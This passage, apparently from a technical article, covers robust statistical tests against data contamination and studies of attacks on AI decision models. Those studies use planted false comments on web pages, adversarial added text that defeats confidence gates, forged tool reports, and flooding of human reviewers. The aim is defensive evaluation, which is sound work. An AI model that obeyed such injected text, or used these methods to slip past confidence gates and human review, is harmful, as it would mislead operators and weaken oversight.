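Saha and Ramdas tested the method on simulated data from the same two bell curves. They replaced 1% of the readings with noise from a Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values. When the null hypothesis was true, the robust test's evidence did not grow, while the ordinary likelihood ratio fluctuated widely. When the alternative was true, the robust test's evidence grew faster at 0.1% contamination than at 1% or 10%. On clean data, the growth of the robust test's evidence approached that of the ordinary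 test as the assumed contamination level fell.

These results agree with the theory, but they are averages of only ten runs, and the noise was random rather than chosen by an opponent. Saha and Ramdas also gave the test the correct value of ε in every contaminated simulation, so the simulations do not show what happens when a designer underestimates the attacker.

### Learning where to clip

Huber's clipping limits are set for the pair of distributions that is hardest to tell apart, so his test uses evidence inefficiently when the real data are easier to distinguish. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, address this with a test that estimates the alternative from past observations and recalculates both limits before each new one. A poor estimate slows detection but does not raise the false-alarm rate, because each observation's factor has an expected value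 of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, whatever the estimate.

In 10,000 simulations comparing the methods, each observation fell into one of four categories. The null hypothesis allowed any distribution within 0.05 of equal probabilities, and the data came from a distribution with probabilities of 37%, 8%, 30% and 25%. The learning test took an average of 98.1 observations to reach a threshold of 20, compared with 195.3 for the test with fixed worst-case limits and 52.7 for an ideal test given the true distribution.

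Learning thus halved the detection time in this example, although the test needs an initial period to learn. The proof that the test controls false alarms covers independent observations from one fixed distribution. It does not explicitly cover the attacker in the 2024 model, who can change the distortion after every observation.

### Why a burst escapes the cap

Limits on individual readings do not prevent a spike attack. In the 3.5% row of the table, five readings of 10 raise the e-process to about 219, and an attacker who controls a whole batch can deliver all five in one update.

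The attack violates the assumptions of Ville's inequality, so this case does not contradict it. Under the model, the attacker can distort each reading's distribution by at most 3.5%, but dictating a reading moves its distribution almost 100% of the way from P₀. Five forged readings among 1,000 are 0.5% of the total, but that low overall rate does not protect the test if it can stop during the burst.

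Khosravi and Huo (2026) prove in *Certified Corruption Budgets* that raising ε does not solve the problem. They consider contests between two AI models, with the null hypothesis that one model has at most a 50% chance of beating the other. A forged win is a win with probability 1, so its distribution is at least 0.5 away from every distribution that the null hypothesis allows. But if ε is 0.5 or more, the contaminated null hypothesis includes every possible win rate. A valid test is then no more likely to detect a real advantage than to raise a false alarm.

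A designer can instead limit the weight of a whole batch. The 2024 test doesn't require an observation to be a single reading, so ten readings can count as one observation. If up to 3.5% of batches may be false, Huber's equation gives a cap of about 17 per batch in the sensor example, so one wholly false batch cannot reach 100. Detecting a real fault takes at least two batches, or 20 readings, compared with an average of about 14 readings when the cap applies to individual readings.

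Two false batches in a row would still raise the evidence to almost 300. The cap has to apply to the largest group of observations that the attacker can corrupt together, which may be a batch, a source or a longer period. A cap on each source protects against ten copies of one car's road report only if the system can tell that they came from the same car. If an attacker poses as ten independent cars, the system applies a separate cap to each one.

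### Counting the forged records a conclusion can survive

Khosravi and Huo replace the contamination rate with a count. They give each conclusion a corruption tolerance, the number of corrupted records it can withstand. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, either the conclusion is correct or the attacker has corrupted more records than its tolerance. This guarantee holds at all times simultaneously, whether the corrupted records arrive together or separately, and even if the attacker watches every published tolerance.

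Their method uses a gambler who bets that model A beats model B. For a fixed bet size λ, a win multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ/2 and a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ/2. If K is the current wealth, the tolerance is

log(αK) / c, rounded down,

where c is the most evidence that one corrupted record can add. The formula takes the evidence beyond the usual threshold of 1/α and divides it by the attacker's largest possible contribution per record.

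For example, suppose A wins 600 of 1,000 votes, α is 5% and λ is 0.2. A win then multiplies wealth by 1.1 and a loss by 0.9. The logarithm of the final wealth is 600 × log 1.1 + 400 × log 0.9, or about 15.04. Subtracting the threshold of 3.00 leaves 12.05. Each forged win adds log 1.1, or about 0.095, so the conclusion holds even if up to 126 of A's votes were forged.

An attacker who sees a genuine loss and changes it to a win does more damage than one who forges a vote, because the change removes evidence against A and adds evidence for it. This raises the largest contribution to log(1.1/0.9), or 0.201, and lowers the tolerance to 60. Khosravi and Huo prove that the larger allowance is necessary. If the test uses the allowance for forged votes, its guarantee fails with a probability approaching one against an attacker who flips votes after seeing them.

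Model A leads by 200 votes, so removing 200 forged wins or reversing 100 flipped votes would tie the two models. The method tolerates only 126 forged wins or 60 flipped votes because it must also allow for chance. Large bets can establish a conclusion sooner, but small bets eventually give larger tolerances. Khosravi and Huo therefore run 14 bet sizes at once and combine the results.

They applied the method to 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models. In replays of these votes, a few hundred rigged votes made standard confidence intervals support false rankings. The new method remained valid, and rankings of clearly separated models could withstand about 2,000 forged votes. When the method tested all pairs together, it could not establish that one version of GPT-4o ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even with a tolerance of zero.

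A threshold system could use the same idea by acting only if its conclusion would still hold with as many false records as an attacker could plausibly supply. A traffic service that expects up to ten forged reports could close a road only when the tolerance is at least ten. Someone still has to estimate the number of forged reports, because the tolerance doesn't measure how many records are false. Waiting for more genuine reports also delays the response to a real blockage.

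### What an adaptive attacker can gain

In *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, Modak, Bakshi and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who sees every past observation before choosing the distribution of the next one, rather than planning every choice beforehand. Each hypothesis has a fixed set of distributions from which the attacker must choose. The two sets do not overlap, and any outcome possible under one hypothesis is also possible under the other.

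In the payment example, honest customers might fail between 5% and 15% of checks and hijackers between 30% and 50%. The hardest rates to tell apart are 15% and 30%, where a payment on a hijacked account adds only 0.07 to the total on average, compared with 0.31 when the rates are 10% and 40%. The total then takes about 42 payments to reach a threshold of 3, instead of ten. A hijacker can cause this delay by always failing 30% of checks, and cannot weaken the average evidence further by adapting to past results.

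Modak and colleagues measure performance by error exponents, which describe how quickly each error probability falls as the number of observations grows. A test with a fixed number of observations must trade the exponent for false alarms against the one for missed detections. Modak and colleagues prove that a sequential test can attain both of the exponents that a fixed-length test could approach only one at a time. Their test keeps two running totals, one for each verdict, and stops when either reaches its threshold. It needs two because the pair of distributions that is hardest to tell apart can depend on the direction of the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

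*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) studies tests with a fixed number of observations. It compares adaptive attackers, who see the full dataset before acting, with non-adaptive attackers, who act without seeing the data. Up to constant factors, a test needs no more data against an adaptive attacker at contamination level ε than against a non-adaptive attacker at a slightly higher level.

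Misjudging ε can matter far more. Vallinayagam and colleagues construct pairs of distributions for which a tiny relative increase in contamination greatly increases the amount of data needed. For some pairs, a clipped test designed for slightly too little contamination becomes about as unreliable as a coin toss as the data grow, with its two error probabilities adding up to almost 1. Overestimating ε avoids this failure but can require far more observations.

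These are worst cases, built from observations with only three possible values, and they do not imply that every clipped test is this fragile. Small enough contamination barely changes the amount of data needed. But a designer can't assume that a test built for 3% contamination will work almost as well at 3.1%.

### Tests that may abstain

A test can also abstain when the data fit neither hypothesis. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran, 2025) allows this only when an attacker has interfered. Abstaining on clean data counts as an error, so the test cannot avoid mistakes by always abstaining.

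The detector waits for a fixed number of observations, then compares their overall distribution with each hypothesis. If the Kullback-Leibler divergence from one hypothesis is small enough, the detector chooses that hypothesis. Otherwise it abstains.

Suppose the invented account makes 200 payments, each with a 10% chance of failing if the account is honest and 40% if someone has hijacked it. If the detector allows a divergence of 0.05, it returns "honest" for observed failure rates from about 2.1% to 20.7% and "hijacked" from about 25.0% to 55.7%. It abstains at any other rate. An honest account's failure rate would fall outside the "honest" range less than once in 10,000 times. If all 200 payments failed, the detector would abstain, whereas a likelihood-ratio test would treat the failures as overwhelming evidence of hijacking.

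Managoli and colleagues analyse three kinds of attacker, all of whom see the genuine data before changing anything. One has a fixed probability of being able to replace each observation, another can replace a fixed number of randomly chosen observations, and the strongest chooses which observations to replace, up to a fixed fraction. Even the strongest gains nothing by placing the changes in a burst, because the detector waits for all the data and ignores their order. Waiting for all the data also means that the detector cannot raise an alarm early.

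They also calculate the best attainable error exponents against each attacker. Once the designer has fixed the two exponents for clean data, the two exponents for wrong verdicts under attack can reach their best values together, so reducing false alarms under attack does not require accepting more missed detections.

This result does not limit how often an attacker can force the detector to abstain, because abstaining under attack does not count as an error. An honest account would typically have 20 failures in the 200 payments. An attacker must turn 30 passes into failures to get the verdict "hijacked", but only 22 to make the detector abstain.

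## Confidence thresholds in AI decision models

A confidence gate carries out an AI model's answer automatically if the model's confidence is high enough, and sends every other case to a person. This works well as long as wrong answers tend to have low confidence. Ordinary mistakes often do, but an attacker who can write part of the input may be able to cause wrong answers with high confidence.

### What a decision model returns

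A decision model picks one answer from a fixed list and returns a probability for each option. It doesn't write text or explain its choice. A company might use one to route a complaint, rank a software flaw or choose the next click in a web browser. TypeSafe AI launched its decision model, Jev, in September 2026. OpenAI offers Luna Decisions, built on its GPT-6 Luna model, and Microsoft offers Microsoft Decision-1.

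Speed is a large part of the appeal of AI decision models. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Attack, Different Judge* that Jev took a median of 0.7 seconds to check a request for harmful content, while five general-purpose language models took 4 to 24 seconds.

For a question with n options, Jev also converts the largest probability, p, into a confidence score:

confidence = (n × p − 1) / (n − 1).

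The confidence score is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. A score of 0.7 requires a largest probability of 0.85 with two options, but only 0.73 with ten. Researchers often skip this conversion and treat the largest probability as the confidence, so an operator needs to know whether the gate uses the score or the probability.

The exact confidence threshold can decide the outcome of a case. In one example from *JevBreak*, a scanner has found a password-like string in public code, and Jev must decide whether it is a real credential or a placeholder. The credential was real, but after an attacker added text, Jev 1.13 classified it as a placeholder with a probability of 0.84, and Jev 1.14 did so with a probability of 0.80. A threshold of 0.85 would have sent both cases to a person, while a threshold of 0.80 would have let both versions dismiss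 a live credential.

### Calibration and the inputs behind it

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the answers to which it assigns a 90% probability should be correct. TypeSafe trains Jev to be calibrated.

The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

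calibration error = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|.

A model that is 80% confident in every answer and right half the time has a calibration error of 30%.

A model's calibration describes only the inputs on which it was measured. Suppose a calibrated model gives a probability of 0.9 to 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct. An attacker who learns what the other 100 inputs have in common can submit only inputs of that kind. The model still returns 0.9 each time but is always wrong. The attacker can also write inputs unlike anything in the original test, and an outdated document can have a similar effect even if nobody meant to deceive. The error guarantee of Wald's test has the same limitation.

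### False comments on 1,440 web pages

In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how badly calibration can fail. They built 1,440 artificial web pages, each with a small calculation task for a model that controls a browser. Each page shows some numbers, a comment from an outsider and two to four buttons. For example, a page might give A as 2 and B as 3, and the model must press "True" if A is larger and "False" otherwise. The tasks cover six kinds of calculation at eight levels of difficulty.

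Every page has three versions, which differ only in the comment. In the clean version, the comment makes no claim about the answer. In the false-conclusion version, it states a wrong answer. In the false-evidence version, it misstates what the numbers or symbols mean, so that a correct calculation leads to the wrong button. Li, Wu and colleagues fixed every comment in advance and did not adapt it to the model's responses.

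The four models tested chose the right button on an average of 91.0% of clean pages. On 81.2% of tasks, at least one of the two false comments led the model to the wrong button the attacker had chosen. The average calibration error rose from 2.6% on clean pages to 36.7% with false conclusions and 36.1% with false evidence.

| Model | Calibration error, clean | False conclusion | False evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
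| Jev 1.13 | 2.2% | 47.2% | 41.1% |
| Jev 1.14 | 1.7% | 6.9% | 52.8% |
| Luna Decisions | 3.4% | 45.7% | 11.8% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 3.3% | 46.9% | 38.6% |

Two of the eight figures under attack are much lower than the rest. With false evidence, Luna Decisions made many mistakes but also became less confident, averaging 55% confidence and 45% accuracy. Jev 1.14 mostly resisted false conclusions, but it chose the attacker's button on 70.6% of pages with false evidence, compared with 60.7% for its predecessor, Jev 1.13.

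False conclusions were more effective on hard tasks, and false evidence was more effective on easy ones. Li, Wu and colleagues suggest that a model falls back on a stated answer when the calculation is too hard to do in one step, but reliably does an easy calculation using the false numbers. A model that is better at the task is therefore less vulnerable to false conclusions but more vulnerable to false evidence.

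### How a stricter gate can raise the error rate

Raising the confidence threshold to reduce wrong actions works on clean pages, but it made the accepted decisions of Jev 1.13 less reliable on pages with false comments.

| Pages | Gate | Accepted, of 1,440 | Wrong | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | 1,251 | 9 | 0.7% |
| Clean | 0.95 | 1,091 | 2 | 0.2% |
| False conclusion | 0.80 | 924 | 696 | 75.3% |
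| False conclusion | 0.95 | 484 | 464 | 95.9% |
| False evidence | 0.80 | 700 | 586 | 83.7% |
| False evidence | 0.95 | 350 | 317 | 90.6% |

With false conclusions, raising the gate from 0.8 to 0.95 removed 440 decisions, 232 wrong and 208 right. Only 228 of the decisions accepted at 0.8 were right, so the stricter gate removed 91% of the right decisions and 33% of the wrong ones. Raising a gate increases the error rate whenever the decisions it removes are more accurate than those it keeps.

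That ordering occurs because a false comment weakens right answers even when it doesn't change them. Among the tasks Jev 1.13 solved on the clean page, a false conclusion lowered the probability of the correct button in 98.6% of cases. Right answers under attack therefore tend to have moderate probabilities, while answers the comment has changed often have high ones.

The stricter gate still reduced the number of wrong actions, from 696 to 464. Its value depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 pages contain a false conclusion and that the rates in the table apply. A gate of 0.8 accepts about 110 wrong actions, 48 of them on attacked pages, and sends about 1,340 pages to human reviewers. A gate of 0.95 accepts about 46, 32 of them on attacked pages, and sends about 2,470 to reviewers. The stricter gate more than halves the number of wrong actions, mainly by removing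 mistakes on pages that were not attacked, but it almost doubles the reviewers' work.

### Studies in which the gate held

Li, Huang and colleagues reached a more favourable result for Jev 1.13. They used it to decide whether to pass, review or block requests to an AI assistant, and assumed that a person would check any verdict with a confidence below 0.7. Before any attack, Jev flagged 79 of 100 harmful requests. The strongest attack they found on this task weakened 19 of those 79 verdicts. Twelve changed from "block" to "review" and seven changed to "pass".

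All seven escapes had a confidence below 0.7, so the gate would have sent them all to a person. Only one of the 19 weakened verdicts reached 0.7, and it had moved only to "review".

This evidence is encouraging but limited. None of the seven cases was confident, but the true share of confident escapes could still be as high as about 35% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). The attack also changed the request in the message, so passing the message was not necessarily a mistake.

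Input moderation was also one of Jev's stronger tasks. Li, Huang and colleagues tried attacks that had never worked there on phishing emails Jev had flagged, and 19–29% of those emails got through. They did not test the confidence gate on them.

*JevBreak* covers more models and gives its attacker far more attempts. It tested seven decision models on 240 real texts, including complaints, contract clauses and computer code. For each text, the attacker tried to obtain every wrong answer in turn, with up to 256 queries for each. The right-hand column below shows the share of decisions originally made with a probability of at least 0.85 that the attacker changed to a wrong answer also at or above 0.85.

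| Models | Attacks that succeeded | Confident decisions changed and still past the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13, Jev 1.14, strands-2B, clef | 32–69% | 0.3–4.9% |
| decider-4b, Luna Decisions | 79% and 88% | about 20% |
| GLiNER2.5 | 99% | nearly 90% |

The gate helped clef most. Attacks on that model succeeded 69% of the time, but most of the wrong answers had probabilities too low to pass. The gate was almost useless for GLiNER2.5, whose median probability for a wrong answer under attack was 0.99.

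Luna Decisions and clef were both right on about 95% of the original texts, but one model's confident decisions were much safer than the other's. Measuring accuracy on clean inputs alone would not have revealed this difference.

### Why the results differ

How well a confidence threshold protects against attacks depends partly on the model. Attacks on Luna Decisions succeeded between 84% and 92% of the time, whether the original decision was clear or close. Attacks on Jev succeeded 62% of the time when the decision was close but only 21% of the time when it was clear. A threshold that accepts only clear decisions therefore protects Jev better than it protects Luna Decisions.

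Neither the choice of model nor the number of attempts can fully explain the results. Jev 1.13 did well in two of the studies and badly in the third. The attacker in *JevBreak* could make hundreds of queries, but the comments that defeated the gate on the web pages were fixed in advance.

The task probably matters more. False evidence on a web page leaves the model with a simple calculation that has one clear but wrong answer. In the moderation test, the attack lowered the estimated severity of a request the model could still read in full, so the verdict tended to fall near a boundary, where confidence is low.

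Results within *JevBreak* also support this. When Jev classified a complaint or a contract clause by its content, only 3–9% of attacks succeeded, because the added text had to contradict evidence that was still present. When the task was to identify which file a bug fix had changed, at least 83% of attacks succeeded on every model. Several files were plausible, so the added text did not have to contradict anything.

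Each attack in *JevBreak* ended as soon as the model chose the wrong answer, with no attempt to raise that answer's probability further. For the four models on which the gate held, the median probability of such an answer was between 0.61 and 0.75. An attacker who knew the gate was at 0.85 would have had a reason to continue. The low rates at which attacks passed the gate on those models therefore reflect accidental successes, and a deliberate attempt might succeed more often.

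*S1-EC* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts confident errors separately. The attacker could practise on 50 other tasks from each benchmark but had only one attempt at each new task. Averaged over four benchmarks, the attack changed 72.0% of all decisions by Jev 1.14 from right to wrong, and 57.5% of all decisions counted as high-confidence successes for the attacker. A success was high-confidence if the leading answer was more than 0.2 ahead of the runner-up both before and after the attack. This definition is loose, because a probability just above 0.6 is enough on a two-option question. Many of these answers might not pass a gate of 0.85, but some would, since Wang and colleagues describe wrong answers with probabilities of 0.87 and 0.99.

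An operator therefore cannot judge a gate's safety from a published average, or even from a test of the previous version. *JevBreak* compared the two versions of Jev on 981 attacks against decisions that both had originally made correctly. The newer version resisted 107 attacks that had defeated the older one, but failed against 57 that the older one had resisted.

### Flooding the reviewers

A confidence gate can also create extra work for human reviewers when attacks fail. In *JevBreak*, 66% to 91% of the failed attacks on confident decisions, depending on the model, still lowered confidence in the correct answer below 0.85, which would have sent the case to a person.

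Suppose a service makes 10,000 decisions a day and sends 1,000 of them to reviewers. An attacker submits another 2,000 cases that would normally pass the gate, but doesn't change any answers. At the rates above, reviewers would still receive 1,320 to 1,820 extra cases, more than doubling their work. They may then take longer over each case or check it less carefully, and either could help someone trying to get a different case past them. Raising the threshold stops more wrong answers but also makes the review queue easier to fill.

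Li, Huang and colleagues tested a weaker form of flooding by making one fixed addition to harmless requests. For three general-purpose models of the GLM family, the share of harmless requests that did not pass rose from 9–12% to 19–31%. The effect on Jev was no larger than its normal variation. This result counts less in Jev's favor, though, because Jev already flagged 27% of harmless requests without an attack, more than any of the other five models in that comparison.

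The contrast with *JevBreak* is probably due to the effort put into each attack, since *JevBreak* tailored the added text to each case. Its successful attacks took a median of 17 to 72 queries, depending on the model, and cost between 0.2 and 2 US cents each. At such prices, an attacker can flood a queue for far less than it costs to have people read the cases.

### Tools that report false confidence

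The confidence can also come from outside the model. Security teams investigate alerts with language models, which combine reports from several detection tools. Each report has its own label and confidence. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026) studies what happens when some of those reports are false.

Four tools classified records of network traffic as harmless or as one of five kinds of attack. A language model then used their reports to choose a label or refer the case to a human analyst. Zhang replaced the reports of one, two or three tools with false ones that all gave the same wrong label. In the main tests, the false reports had matched confidence, drawn from the values that the same tool gives when it is right, so the model could not detect the change from the confidence value alone. In a separate test, Zhang set the confidence of one false report to fixed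 values between 0.5 and 0.99.

When one of four tools gave false reports, two small open models that just read the reports were right in 50–72% of cases. When three tools gave false reports, the models were right in at most 8% of cases, or at most 13% when asked to reason step by step.

The models adopted a single overconfident tool's wrong label in at most 9% of cases, however high the tool's confidence, but they referred more cases to people. The referral rate of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 1% when the false report had a confidence of 0.5 to 13% at 0.99, and to 25–34% with matched confidence. A larger model from the same family referred cases even more often. Inflated confidence in one tool's reports can therefore overload analysts even when the investigating model does not adopt the false label.

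Disagreement between uncorrupted tools had a similar effect. The other small model, Llama-3.1-8B, referred 63% of 300 records with such disagreement to people. Simple statistical rules classified at least 99% of the same records correctly.

These models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026, and larger models may weigh the reports better. But no model can tell from a confidence score alone whether the tool that reported it is trustworthy, especially when an attacker has copied the tool's usual scores.

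### Checks that the attacker cannot reach

Zhang's remedy ignores the confidence each tool reports and gives every tool one equal vote. This limits each tool's influence, much as clipping limits the influence of a single observation. The system then checks the winning label against the original traffic data by finding the most similar records with known labels. The false reports do not affect this check. If the check contradicts the vote, or if the tools disagree too much, a language model or a fixed rule makes the final decision.

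With three false tools, the language model was right in 84–88% of cases when it had this extra information and in at most 8% when it didn't. The fixed rule was right every time with one or two false tools and in 80–83% of cases with three. On harmless and uncorrupted traffic, the system called the language model for only 0.4% of records.

The result is stronger evidence about the independent check than about the language model. Used alone, the comparison with known examples was right in every condition, so a system that ignored all four tools would have done better. When Zhang introduced errors into the examples, they carried over into the combined system, which still beat the alternatives when two or more tools were false. With one false tool or none, counting the comparison as a fifth vote worked better than letting it overrule the tools.

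An earlier version of the system gave more weight to tools with a good record, which made it less accurate. When the same two tools gave false results throughout, the fixed rule was right in 77% of cases with these weights and in all cases without them. The weighting had removed the correct label from the shortlist before the independent check could confirm it.

A second decision model is a much weaker check, because two models that read the same added text can make the same mistake, just as the two markets both recorded the false price of DAI. *JevBreak* counted 641 attacks against decisions that all seven models had originally made correctly. Every attack succeeded against at least one model, and 72 succeeded against all seven.

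Checking the action instead of the answer gives some protection. Wang and colleagues built an agent in which Jev chose a tool and a generative language model then supplied the details, such as an email's recipient. The attack made Jev choose wrongly in 58.7% of 150 tasks, but an unauthorised action followed in only 24.0%, partly because the second model often refused to supply the details. In another agent, where Jev approved or blocked actions such as refunds, it decided wrongly in 45.3% of tasks, and a violation followed in 17.3%.

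### Warnings in the instructions

An operator can also tell the decision model how to treat text from outsiders. Li, Wu and colleagues tried one instruction to ignore all external information and another to weigh it cautiously against the original records.

The instruction to ignore outsiders reduced the success rate of the false comments against Jev 1.13 from 61.6% to 10.1%, with no loss of accuracy on clean pages. It also restored calibration, with errors of 3.7% and 2.2% for the two kinds of comment. Luna Decisions benefited much less, and the comments still succeeded 41.7% of the time. The instruction is useless for tasks that depend on what outsiders write, such as summarising a forum discussion.

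The cautious instruction made false conclusions less effective against all four models, but made false evidence more effective against three of them. For Jev 1.13, the success rate of false conclusions fell from 62.4% to 43.8%, while that of false evidence rose from 60.7% to 66.7%. Li, Wu and colleagues explain that a model asked to weigh a claim may use it in its calculation. The instruction also failed to make the gate more effective. With it, false evidence turned 53.8% of Jev 1.14's originally correct decisions into errors with a probability of at least 0.8, up from 49.9% without it.

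Wang and colleagues tested a reminder to judge only by the trusted facts and rules, and the replacement of meaningful answer names such as "safe" with neutral codes. The neutral codes worked better, reducing successful attacks on Jev 1.14 from 65.0% to 18.5% on moderation tasks, and high-confidence successes from 53.0% to 10.5%. On a more varied set of decisions, 38.0% of attacks still succeeded.

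Hiding the probabilities from outsiders, which would otherwise show an attacker whether an attempt is working, made little difference in a small test by Li, Huang and colleagues that allowed eight queries per request. The attacker succeeded on 5 of 50 requests to Jev with the probabilities visible and on 4 of 50 with them hidden, although the successful attempts needed more queries when they were hidden.

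### Brief reasoning

Decision models are fast because they answer without writing out intermediate steps. Li, Wu and colleagues tested whether brief reasoning would help, using Luna Decisions and the ordinary chat version of GPT-6 Luna, which share a base model. They chose 48 of the 1,440 tasks, one for each combination of calculation type and difficulty level, and used both false comments for each task. The results below are with the cautious instruction.

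| Version of the model | Correct on 96 misleading pages | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Luna Decisions | 38.5% | 0.29 seconds |
| GPT-6 Luna chat, no reasoning | 68.8% | 1.19 seconds |
| GPT-6 Luna chat, brief reasoning | 95.8% | 1.94 seconds |

The reasoning averaged fewer than 30 tokens, about one sentence. But switching to the chat version, before any reasoning, produced slightly more than half of the improvement and more than half of the delay. More reasoning raised accuracy only slightly, to 99.0%.

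Wang and colleagues also found a generative model much harder to mislead. Their attack changed 4.0% of Qwen-3.8-flash's decisions on one benchmark and 2.1% on another, compared with more than 63% for each of three decision models. The models differ in size and design as well as in how they produce answers, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

*JevBreak* reports less encouraging results for the same two versions of GPT-6 Luna, because its attacker could keep trying. Attacks succeeded 88.2% of the time on Luna Decisions, 76.5% on the chat version without reasoning and 61.3% with brief reasoning. The highest reasoning setting lowered this only to 59.9%. A sentence of reasoning is enough to reject most comments written in advance, but most attacks still succeed when the attacker can keep adjusting the comment. It does raise the cost of each successful attack from 0.7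 cents to about 6 cents.

The chat version also returned no probabilities in that test, so a confidence gate would have nothing to compare with its threshold. *JevBreak* estimated them by asking the same question nine times and counting the answers. That takes nine calls per decision and yields only ten possible values, which have not been trained to match how often the model is right.

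## Alternating evidence that keeps the total below the threshold

Harmless payments lower the CUSUM total by design, because otherwise occasional failures would eventually raise an alarm on every honest account. An on-off attacker exploits this by following each burst of harmful payments with enough harmless ones to bring the total back down.

### How long an attacker can stay active

Suppose an on-off attacker wants to keep the average CUSUM total at or below a ceiling h′, which they set somewhat below the detector's threshold h. On average, an active step adds KL(f1, f0) to the total and a quiet one subtracts KL(f0, f1). Kurt and colleagues show that the attacker must then keep to

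active steps ≤ h′ / KL(f1, f0) and quiet steps > h′ / KL(f0, f1).

For the sensor whose readings follow N(0,1) normally and N(1,1) under attack, a reading of x adds x − 1/2 to the total, and both divergences equal 0.5. With a ceiling of 3, the attacker can be active for at most 6 readings and must then stay inactive for at least 7.

The share of time the attacker can be active doesn't depend on the ceiling. It must be less than KL(f0, f1) / (KL(f1, f0) + KL(f0, f1)), which is 50% for the sensor and 42% for the payment account. A higher threshold therefore allows longer bursts but not a larger share. With a ceiling of 30, the attacker could tamper with 60 readings in a row. Detectors that must rarely give false alarms need high thresholds, so they are the most exposed to long bursts.

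The condition is necessary, but meeting it does not guarantee escape. It assumes that every step has its average effect, but real readings vary. Because the total cannot fall below zero, low readings cannot always offset high ones, so this variation works against the attacker. Starting from a total of zero, six active readings bring the average total to about 3.45, above the ceiling of 3.

Alternating delays detection, but an attacker who continues for long enough will probably be caught, because individual totals can cross the threshold even when the average stays low. If the threshold is 5, each burst of six readings has at least a 21% chance of raising the alarm, so the attacker has at most a 10% chance of getting through ten bursts undetected. A constant attack would raise the alarm after about ten readings on average.

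The power-grid detector makes the attacker's timing even harder because it estimates the state of the grid from past readings, and these estimates remain wrong for a while after the false data stop. Kurt and colleagues point out that the total may therefore keep rising at the start of a quiet period, so the attacker has to stop early enough for it to stay below the threshold.

### Testing each update separately

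As a countermeasure, Kurt and colleagues run a one-shot gate, known as a Shewhart test, alongside CUSUM. It tests the log-likelihood ratio of each update separately, so there is no running total for a quiet period to reduce. A persistence rule, which waits for several crossings before acting, would miss a burst that lasts only one update.

They tested the combination on a simulated grid with 23 meters. The attacker was active for one interval in every four, and an attack counted as missed if the detector had not found it within 50 intervals. Adding the Shewhart test made almost no difference when the designer accepted frequent false alarms, but when false alarms had to be rare, the combined detector missed significantly fewer attacks than CUSUM alone. It detected ordinary persistent attacks slightly more slowly for the same false-alarm rate, because every extra test adds false alarms.

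The Shewhart test needs strong evidence within a single update. Each update in the grid combines 115 measurements, so it can supply far more evidence than a reading from a lone sensor. On the example sensor, CUSUM with a threshold of 5 raises a false alarm about once in 930 readings. A Shewhart test with the same false-alarm rate would detect an individual attacked reading only about 2% of the time.

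### Keeping Wald's test undecided

Wald's test has no floor, but an attacker can exploit the gap between its two boundaries, which are 20 and 0.05 in the payment example.

Suppose a hijacker makes a payment fail whenever the likelihood ratio is 1 or less and pass whenever it is above 1. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 4 and each pass multiplies it by 2/3, so the ratio goes 4, 2.67, 1.78, 1.19, 0.79, 3.16 and so on. It always stays between 2/3 and 4, and the test never ends, although about 23% of the payments fail.

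This strategy requires the hijacker to control each outcome. A hijacker who could only set the failure rate at 23%, with chance deciding which payments fail, would gain much less. The ratio would move up and down at random until it reached one of the boundaries, which would take about 16 payments on average, ignoring overshoot, compared with about 9 for an ordinary hijacked account and about 12 for an honest one.

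A real payment company eventually has to pay out the money or refuse. If it treats undecided accounts as honest at the deadline, the hijacker wins by keeping the test undecided. If it freezes them, someone who can cause failures on a competitor's account can get that account frozen without producing enough evidence for a verdict. If it sends them to human reviewers, an attacker can fill the review queue. The company could also pick whichever verdict the ratio favours at the deadline, but then the hijacker only needs the ratio to be on the honest side of 1 on that day.

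The company could investigate an account for tampering if it is still undecided after 60 payments, since fewer than 2% of ordinary accounts, honest or hijacked, would remain undecided that long. Some of the accounts investigated would belong to honest customers whose real failure rate lies between the two rates the test assumes, perhaps because their phones are unreliable.

### The break-even share of misconduct

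Reputation systems score people or machines on their past behaviour, and on-off attackers can exploit them in the same way. Suppose a good act raises a trust score by g and a bad one lowers it by l. If a share s of all acts is bad, the score changes on average by

(1 − s) × g − s × l

per act. This is zero when s = g/(g + l). An attacker who misbehaves less often than that gains trust over time. The break-even share is 50% when gains and losses are equal, and 10% when a bad act costs nine times what a good act earns. The limits for CUSUM and Wald's test follow the same formula, with g as the amount that harmless evidence takes off the total and l as the amount that harmful evidence adds.

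Some systems calculate trust as the fraction of good acts. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (Kang and Wu, 2014) studies such scores in networks where viewers pass pieces of video to one another and an attacker may send corrupted ones. An attacker who corrupts one piece in three keeps a score of about 0.67. In the paper's simulations, an attacker active 20% of the time kept a score above 0.8.

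The longer the record of good evidence, the more corrupted evidence the attacker can send before the score falls to 0.5. After 1,000 good pieces, the attacker can send 1,000 corrupted ones in a row before the score falls that far. CUSUM has a floor to prevent good evidence from building up and offsetting later corrupted evidence in this way.

### Slow gain and fast loss

The usual defence is to make trust slow to gain and quick to lose. Kang and Wu propose the formula

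trust = e^(−ρ × corrupted pieces) × clean pieces / (clean pieces + η).

In the simulations, η is 1 and ρ is ln 2, so each corrupted piece halves the score. Clean pieces can bring the second factor close to 1 but never above it. When an attacker corrupted every other piece, the score fell below 0.1 within ten pieces, while the simple fraction stayed at 0.5 or more.

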